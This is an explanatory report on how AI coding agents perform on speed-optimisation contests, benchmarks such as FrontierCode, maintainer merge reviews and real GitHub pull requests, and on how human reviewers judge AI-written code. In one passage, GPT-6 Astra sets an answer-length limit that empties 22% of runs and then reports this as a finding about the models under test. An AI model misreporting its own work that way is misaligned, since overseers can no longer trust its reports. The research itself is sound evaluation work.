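METR's own experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. People had already improved the program many times, so an agent had to go beyond the obvious changes. METR started six long runs from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

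METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though it says this estimate is very uncertain. After the agents had spent more than $10,000, their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At METR's rate, $3,000 of human work would buy an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR timed them again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and the agents' progress charts recorded the best time so far. An agent that tries enough useless changes will eventually get a lucky time and count it as progress. A graded goal therefore didn't help models that couldn't distinguish improvements from noise.

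METR explains the short horizons by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can reach only some of the apples, and it picks those with little effort. Running it again gains little because those apples are gone, while a person can go on to reach others. Agents in earlier benchmarks also beat people on small budgets and lost to them on large ones. On this evidence, agents reach a good solution quickly and then stall, so they can look much like satisficers even when nothing tells them to stop.

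The experiment has several limits. Experiments on expensive hardware made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more economical setup would lower that cost but probably not raise the largest speed-up. METR also doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on this contest. The score measured only speed, and METR thinks only about 70% of even the best models' contributions were good enough to merge by the standards of the contest's maintainer.

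Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran many agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest record claimed by a human was 2,600. GPT-5.5, in 18th place, got down to 3,234, closing 8.1% of that gap. Kimi K2.7, in 19th, closed 7.2%, and GLM 5.3 set no record. These figures describe the weaker end of the field.

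Newer models do help people reach a given result sooner. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured people and models working together and had no group working without AI, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the model's own ideas.

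Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers shows a similar improvement between models. Candidates must make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible on an imaginary machine. Yi's *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* repeats Anthropic's published scores. Claude Opus 4 reached 2,164 cycles after many hours of work. Another listed result, also from an Opus model, was 1,790 cycles, or 17% fewer.

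Newer models improve programs that already work when they have a number to reduce, as the reward account implies. Another possible explanation is that companies have trained their models hardest on tasks of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one model the same programming task twice, once with a pass mark and once with a score, and compare the working programs on qualities that neither version measured.

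Judgement does seem to lag behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability update, included open-ended tasks from AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task tests code quality, but deciding whether a design will be easy to extend in two years also takes judgement, and a training run ends too soon to check the answer.

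### The C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of agents write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and that the compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three families of processor. In *Link*, a short blog post, sahilds1 (2026) adds that the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and that the compiler can also handle widely used database programs such as SQLite and Postgres. The compiler has limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, including no support for 16-bit x86 code, an old format for Intel-type processors.

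Few projects suit automatic checking as well as a C compiler. Any existing C program can serve as a test, and GCC, a long-established compiler, can serve as a reference. Carlini still had to design the tests and feedback very carefully, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests actually posed. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, an article about the project, quotes him as saying that the checking program must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

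Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and was generally impressed. But Willison's post about the review, also titled *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights Lattner's judgement that the compiler resembles "a competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong undergraduate team might produce. To pass the tests, the compiler had to work on very large real programs, but it didn't need an original design. A compiler that can build Linux may also still be hard for a person to extend.

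The reward account fits this outcome, but imitation could also explain it. Writing a compiler is a standard exercise in computer science courses, so a model trained on public material would have seen the textbook design many times.

Calling the compiler merely adequate is also debatable, because a better one might not have been available at a reasonable cost. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled labour, $20,000 pays for about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. No expert could write a 100,000-line compiler in that time. Free compilers such as GCC are better, but the project was meant to test the agents.

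### Rewards for quality

If missing rewards are part of the problem, developers could add them. The simplest rewards use automatic measurements, such as the number of lines, the amount of duplicated code or the share of statements that tests can reach. These are easy to compute and consistent, but a model may improve the measurement without improving the code. For example, a reward for fewer lines favours dense code that is hard to read.

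Developers can instead ask people or another model to grade each program. These graders can recognise poor design that a line count would miss, but they may again favour code that looks familiar. A graded measure of quality such as FrontierCode could in principle provide the score, though a model trained on it might learn its biases.

The size and form of the bonus matter too. If clean code received the same reward as passing the tests, even when the program failed, a tidy program that didn't work would score the same as a clumsy one that did. Developers can avoid this by giving the bonus only to programs that pass. The bonus also has to be large enough to outweigh the advantage of excessive caution. In the earlier example, cautious programs passed 99% of the time and clean ones 95%, which reduced clean code to 10% of the answers. A bonus of 0.1 for clean programs that pass would raise that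 share to about 43%, but the trained model would also fail slightly more often than one that always took precautions. A company that advertises its models' scores on pass-or-fail benchmarks may not want to accept those extra failures.

Suitable training material may also be scarce. Luu has heard that companies buy training environments from outsiders, but that there are few buyers and a seller needs to know someone at one of them. Luu wondered whether anyone would buy an environment for testing or optimisation, two areas where the models' weaknesses are easy to see.

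Quality is harder to turn into a reward in this way, because the right answer depends on the project. A reward for short code would have favoured the nine-line toHeaderValue, but it would also have penalised the model for following the standard more exactly. In another project, that might have been the reason for writing the function.

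## Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

Most coding benchmarks run a fixed set of tests and count a task as solved if the code passes them all. Maintainers apply a stricter standard. They may reject code that passes every test if it is clumsy, ignores the project's conventions, or contains a bug the tests miss. Several groups have measured the gap between the two standards.

### Eighteen tasks in 2025

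An early comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a tool for testing software. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time.

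METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged none of them mergeable. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two were long-winded, fragile or otherwise hard to maintain. One of the four didn't do its main job properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch.

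In one task, the agent had to cut a piece out of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols, counts as one. The human's function takes about 40 lines. The agent's code takes nearly 90, including comments and a second function, and begins with three input checks that the human left out. It also has a branch that can never run, because the code counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero. Like the padding in toHeaderValue, this branch is harmless, and no test of behaviour could detect it. But the agent's version has the advantage of going through the text only once, while the human's first counts the characters and then goes through them again.

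Four passing changes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if maintainers would merge half of all such changes, they would reject all four about 6% of the time. METR's reviewers also weren't maintainers of these projects. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than many others.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR asked maintainers this question in a study published in March 2026. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, with tests to check the solution to each problem. Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

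The AI changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR used the 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would reject any that had failed. To check that assumption, METR also showed the maintainers 31 failing changes, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems, although the 31 changes weren't a random sample.

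The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. They knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones. They had no automatic checks because the changes applied to old versions of the projects, but they knew that each change had passed a set of tests. METR made allowances for the models by deleting debugging files that the agents had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. This made the new study more lenient than the 2025 study, in which every passing change had fallen short on tests. Its tasks were also much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

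### The adjustment for human code

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore took 68% as the score that good code can expect from these reviewers, and divided every model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68.

If the maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of the problems, half the rate for the human solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test results need no adjustment, because all the human solutions pass the tests.

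On average, the models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the problems. Their adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%, which is 24.2 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 13 points either way, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its calculations. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes from their own projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse by comparison. But if they rejected human changes because of real faults, dividing by 0.68 makes the models look better by discounting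 similar faults in their changes.

Much of the disagreement over the human changes seems to have been about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged 90%. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a change as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes reached 80%. Under this looser standard, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

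### Reasons for rejection

For each rejected change, the maintainers chose a main reason: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the rejections for quality involve code that works, so part of the 24-point gap comes from weak tests rather than from models writing clumsy solutions.

The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more changes accepted, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it wrote working solutions whose only fault was poor quality. We would expect this from training that rewards only passing tests. That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, since it improved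 on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
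| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR's only firm conclusion from them is that tests greatly overstate the length of tasks a model can complete to a maintainer's satisfaction.

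These results don't show that the models couldn't have written mergeable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their changes after a reviewer comments. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems and cautions against reading the results as a contest between people and AI. The study used only one simple agent setup, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. It measures the first drafts of 2025 models, not the share of agents' pull requests that projects merge in practice.

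### The dispute over the trend

METR also estimated how quickly the models were improving. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the calculation included only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate. METR therefore considers the evidence for slower improvement weak. The gap between the two rates, by contrast, appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

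Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that acceptance rates had not improved since early 2025. It compares three ways of fitting the five models' rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. The author fitted each to four models at a time and measured how badly it predicted the fifth. The flat line had the lowest average squared error (Brier score), at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope. The author concludes that language models' programming ability had not improved for over a year.

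Taking the square roots gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the three fits are closer than they look. The best-scoring fit is a completely flat line, which implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That conflicts with the large increase in accepted changes that METR reports between 3.5 and 3.7, which is the same increase that the author sees as a step in the chart.

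With only five noisy measurements, a flat line can predict best even when the true rate is rising. Suppose that five models come out at equal intervals, that the true rate rises by b from each model to the next, and that each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared errors in this leave-one-out test are

flat line: 1.25σ² + 3.125b²,

sloping line: 1.82σ².

The flat line therefore does better on average unless b is more than about 0.43σ, or a total rise of about 1.7σ over the five models. With 95 problems per model, σ is roughly six or seven points after the adjustment, so the flat line could easily do better even if the real rise were ten points. The models' actual release dates were unevenly spaced, so this calculation is only a guide to how weak the test is.

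Other readers of the post objected that the sample mixes cheaper and more expensive models, which can hide progress among the best ones, and that it stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers thought were noticeably better at coding. Another reader agreed that models improve only in occasional jumps but thought that the software around them, which feeds them files and runs their tests, had improved steadily. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges the reports of a recent jump but points out that people had said the same throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured the newer models' merge rates as carefully. The data support only the narrower claim that any improvement in mergeability during 2025 was too small for this study to detect.

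### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers newer models, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools.

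The criteria cover whether the code works, breaks anything, follows the project's conventions, and changes more than it needs to. Some checks are ordinary tests. One of the less common checks runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't be testing for the bug. A language model grades readability and design against written instructions.

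Maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning faults that would stop them merging a change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

The share of a model's changes that clear every blocker is usually higher than its overall score, and never lower, because a change that clears them all but misses some of the lesser criteria scores less than 100%. The overall score is therefore not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge.

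One task was to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings, each starting with "warning:". Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of such a warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same output. The user would see the correct output. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

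This is close to a pure case of adequate code, because it behaves correctly and a better version would have taken no more effort. FrontierCode gives it the same score as a program that doesn't run, which shows how severe the scoring can be. The task description told the agent to use the function for every warning but didn't mention the later lines, and a reviewer could have asked for the correction in one sentence.

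Lu and colleagues report results for all 150 tasks (Extended), the 100 hardest (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on each set, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on Extended, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

Because the sets overlap, we can use these figures to estimate how the models did on the easier tasks. If each score is a simple average over the tasks in the set, Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the 50 tasks in Main but not Diamond, and about 87% on the 50 that are only in Extended. For Kimi K2.6 the figures are about 28% and 79%. These are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best level of reasoning effort, which may differ between sets. On the easiest third of the tasks, both models usually produced something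 close to what the maintainers wanted. The 13.4% score is for a selection of the hardest tasks, so it doesn't measure performance on everyday work.

The launch results include no human baseline like the 68% in the maintainer study. A baseline would matter because the benchmark's standard may be higher than the one projects apply. In 60% of the original tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

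### Later scores

By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the best Diamond score had more than doubled. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports Anthropic's figure of 29.3% for Fable 5, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure for GPT-5.5 was 5.7%, while Cognition had published 6.3%, so differences of a point or less on this set probably mean little.

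Cognition later revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version reports only Main and Extended, and gives zero to any run the graders flag for unfair internet use, such as consulting a page that contains the solution. Epoch AI also reviews benchmarks, and its verdict on this one is "Not enough info". Cognition keeps the tasks private so companies can't train models on them, but this secrecy also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check.

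The newest scores appear in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder version in October and listed eight models' results on both.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
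| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The table doesn't label the 1.1 scores as Main or Extended, so they can't be compared with the launch scores. Opus 5.5 is well ahead of where Opus 4.8 began if they are Main scores, but only slightly ahead if they are Extended scores. The Diamond scores are better evidence of progress, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were measured on the same set.

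Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The gap between the best and worst of these models grows from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0, and SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. Harder tasks may reveal differences between models that the older ones didn't. The companies may also have trained some models on tasks more like the older ones.

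Cognition says the new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that an agent should meet requirements it can infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program nearby, a thorough agent would fix it in both places. The prompts are deliberately informal, and Cognition contrasts them with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies exactly which features a program needs and how fast it must run.

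This makes the benchmark realistic but its scores hard to interpret. A model can lose points because its code doesn't work, because it guessed wrong about what the user wanted, or because its code works but is badly designed. Only the last case is adequate code, and the total score doesn't separate the three. If a model scores 45.5%, we can't tell how many of the points it lost were for adequate code.

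### When the tests are wrong

Test results and maintainers' decisions can also differ because the tests are faulty. Lu and colleagues distinguish false positives, where a wrong solution passes, from false negatives, where a right one fails. A right solution may fail, for instance, because a test requires the exact wording of an error message or a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI has also said that tests can reject valid solutions.

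The two errors have opposite effects on a benchmark score. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 solutions are correct. If the tests wrongly accept 10 of the incorrect ones, the model scores 60%. If they wrongly reject 10 of the correct ones, it scores 40%. If they do both, it scores the correct 50%, even though the tests gave the wrong result for 20 solutions. The maintainer study counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection, so if some of those changes were valid, the models' true acceptance rate would be higher than reported. METR repeated its calculation using the error rate from its small check, and the results were similar.

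FrontierCode tries to reduce both errors. Each task's writer tried to pass the grading with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the expected one to see whether the grading would reject it. For open-ended tasks, a language model adjusts the tests before they run to fit superficial choices in the agent's code, such as function names. By Cognition's own count, the benchmark's false-positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. However, a careless change to the tests by the model could let a real fault pass.

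This close checking also found faults in code that maintainers had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found unusual inputs that the merged code handled wrongly. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the project's own version, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect measure of quality too, and the 68% acceptance rate for human changes was earlier evidence of this.

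### Epoch AI's own work

Outside open source, employers face the similar question of whether they could use a model's work as it stands. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested this on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, including programming, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Graders judged the output by the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that the organisation could hand the task over to the model.

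The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have done less than 65% of the work, since the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then wrongly reported this as a finding about the models under test, even though its code may have run without errors.

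The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement. In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

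Both rounds covered only a few tasks at one organisation, and most of those tasks weren't about code quality. Hong and colleagues also removed at least one task, basic charting, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks once models can do them, the average score will understate how much work models can already do to the required standard.

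## How well do reviewers judge AI-written code?

The maintainers in METR's study judged code at the researchers' request. In everyday use of GitHub, people merge most of the pull requests that agents write, but that is evidence of good code only if reviewers usually notice when code is poor.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in fairly popular GitHub projects, which merged 71.48% of them. OpenAI's Codex raises that average, because it opened 21,799 of the pull requests and projects merged 82.59% of those. Projects merged about 51% of the pull requests from the other four agents combined, ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 65% for Cursor. The rate also depends on whether a tool opens a pull request before or after the user has looked over the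 code. Projects will merge more of an agent's code if users submit only what they like than if the agent submits every attempt.

Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks, though the two groups overlap considerably. If we pick one unmerged and one merged pull request at random, the unmerged one changes more lines a little under 60% of the time. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

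The researchers also read 600 rejected pull requests. In 228 of them (38%), no person responded meaningfully before the pull request closed. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automatic checks. Reviewers found the code wrong or incomplete in only 34.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked more closely at the 8,106 bug fixes in the same collection. Projects had merged 65%, closed 26% without merging them and left 9% open. Two of the researchers read 326 of the fixes that were closed without merging and recorded the main reason each was not merged.

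| Main cause | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request solved the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| Fix incorrect or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| Closed after inactivity | 30 | 9.2% |
| Problem obsolete or low priority | 26 | 8.0% |
| Review never finished | 18 | 5.5% |
| Maintainers refused the fix after revisions | 16 | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 4.6% |
| No reason given | 13 | 4.0% |
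| Deployment failed | 10 | 3.1% |
| Other | 10 | 3.1% |
| Build failed | 7 | 2.1% |

About 39% of these fixes failed for technical reasons. Neither study has a category for working code that was too clumsy to merge, although the 16 fixes that maintainers refused after revisions may include some. But METR's maintainers often gave poor quality as their main reason for rejecting code. The more likely explanation seems to be that everyday reviewers apply a looser standard or don't look as hard, though it's also possible that agents' code on GitHub is rarely clumsy enough to reject.

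*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), a smaller study, suggests how quick approval can be. Ghammam and Almukhtar examined 387 agent pull requests that changed build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program from its parts. Developers merged 61.4% of them, mostly as soon as the automatic checks had passed and without editing anything. Many reviewers wrote only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Often that was reasonable, because many changes did little more than update a version number. But in 66 of the 945 files, the agents introduced 364 problems that an automatic checker could find, such as settings that accept any version of an outside component. They removed existing problems from 31 files.

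### Faults in merged code

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, looked for problems in code that reviewers had let through. They took 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents from 206 Python projects and ran SonarQube on the project just before and just after each merge. They counted problems as new only if they were absent from the earlier version, so existing faults didn't count against the fix.

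SonarQube is a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports places that break its rules. It can detect a function call with the wrong number of arguments, a repeated piece of text, an input that a function never uses, or a function with too many nested branches. It has no information about the program's purpose, so it can't determine whether a change fixes the bug or whether a much simpler solution exists. For example, a rule could measure the complexity of toHeaderValue, but it couldn't suggest the existing routine that made most of those lines unnecessary. Some of its warnings also concern code that rarely causes problems, such as a short text repeated three times.

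The researchers conclude that merging does not reliably reflect quality. Of the 1,210 fixes, 190 (about 16%) introduced at least one new problem. SonarQube reported 1,190 problems, 233 of them in a single pull request by Cursor. Almost nine in ten were code smells (signs of poor design), most commonly duplicated text and overly complex functions. Only 48 were bugs, but most were severe. In 23 cases the code called a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program. Larger changes contained more problems, and the number per line didn't differ significantly between agents.

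So reviewers do approve faults, including some that a free tool can find. But SonarQube found no new problems in 84% of the fixes, and the study didn't compare them with human-written fixes. It also left out the 592 unmerged fixes among the 1,802 Python fixes it started with. Checking those too would have shown whether reviewers reject worse code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether merging is even a weak sign of quality.

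### Why reviewers approve weak code

One explanation is that a model's code looks finished. shayon.dev's *Pitfalls of premature closure with LLM assisted coding* (2025) applies to programming the medical term "premature closure", which means settling on the first diagnosis that fits without considering others. For example, if a page loads slowly, the assistant might propose a database index, which speeds up searches. The code is tidy, and the page would probably load faster. The underlying fault might be that the program sends a separate query for every record, but someone who sees a neat, plausible fix has little reason to check. The post argues that this gets worse as models improve, because people look harder at obviously flawed suggestions.

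In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as running a program or pasting in a suggestion. They then marked the actions that seemed to reflect a cognitive bias, a habit of thought that tends to produce poor decisions. They marked 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a language model and about 44% of the others.

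The most common bias, found in 19.3% of the actions involving a model, was what the researchers call instant gratification, which means taking code because it helps now even if it causes problems later. The second most common, at 12.6%, was preferring a suggestion because a machine made it. One developer who didn't want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, pasted in a complete solution from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant and stopped after seven minutes, when he had a version that ran without errors.

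Other developers fixated on their first idea. One copied code for reading a file, got an error, blamed the programming environment and kept duplicating the code before noticing that the file's address was wrong. Developers later undid 43.4% of the actions that showed this fixation, a higher rate than for any other bias.

However, the overall link between bias and wasted work is weak. Developers undid 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model and about 29% of the unbiased ones. These figures may understate the harm, since people undo only the mistakes they notice and may never return to clumsy code that runs. On the other hand, the researchers' categories of bias are broad enough to include thanking a chatbot. The developers were also judging suggestions for their own work, so the results apply only indirectly to people who review someone else's pull request.

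Those reviewers also have to deal with the volume of code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on programmers' own accounts, describes code that comes with no record of why it was written that way and no author to ask. One programmer found a few hours of reading AI-written code more draining than spending twice as long writing code. Another predicted that review would become "performative" if there were more pull requests than reviewers could read thoughtfully.

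*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) describes the results of a November 2026 survey from LeadDev, a publication for people who lead software teams. Of the 377 respondents, 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored it.

Two-thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Time pressure is a likely reason. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, said nobody can read all the code line by line and still do the rest of their job, "so people skim".

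Nearly half of respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. About three-quarters (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking these flags can remove false alarms but doesn't catch faults the tool missed.

CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up, and the survey collected opinions, not counts of missed faults. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so many of the others may have had no records to check their impressions against. The 58% figure would also be easier to interpret with an equivalent figure for colleagues' code, which reviewers may not fully understand either.

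### Experiments with labels and planted faults

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they think a machine wrote it. The participants, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, reviewed four Python files that people had written before AI assistants were common. The researchers had put faults into the files and labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same code with and without it.

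Eye tracking showed that participants spent longer on labelled passages, up to 60% longer on complex ones. In one case, that meant about 15 extra seconds on 25 lines. Shorter eye jumps between points are a sign of closer reading, but participants' jumps were no shorter on the labelled code. Many participants said they had reviewed that code more thoroughly, though the recordings show only that they looked at it for longer.

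A much larger experiment found no effect of the AI label on reviewers' opinions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as written by a junior or very senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Engineers did rate identical code as worse when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

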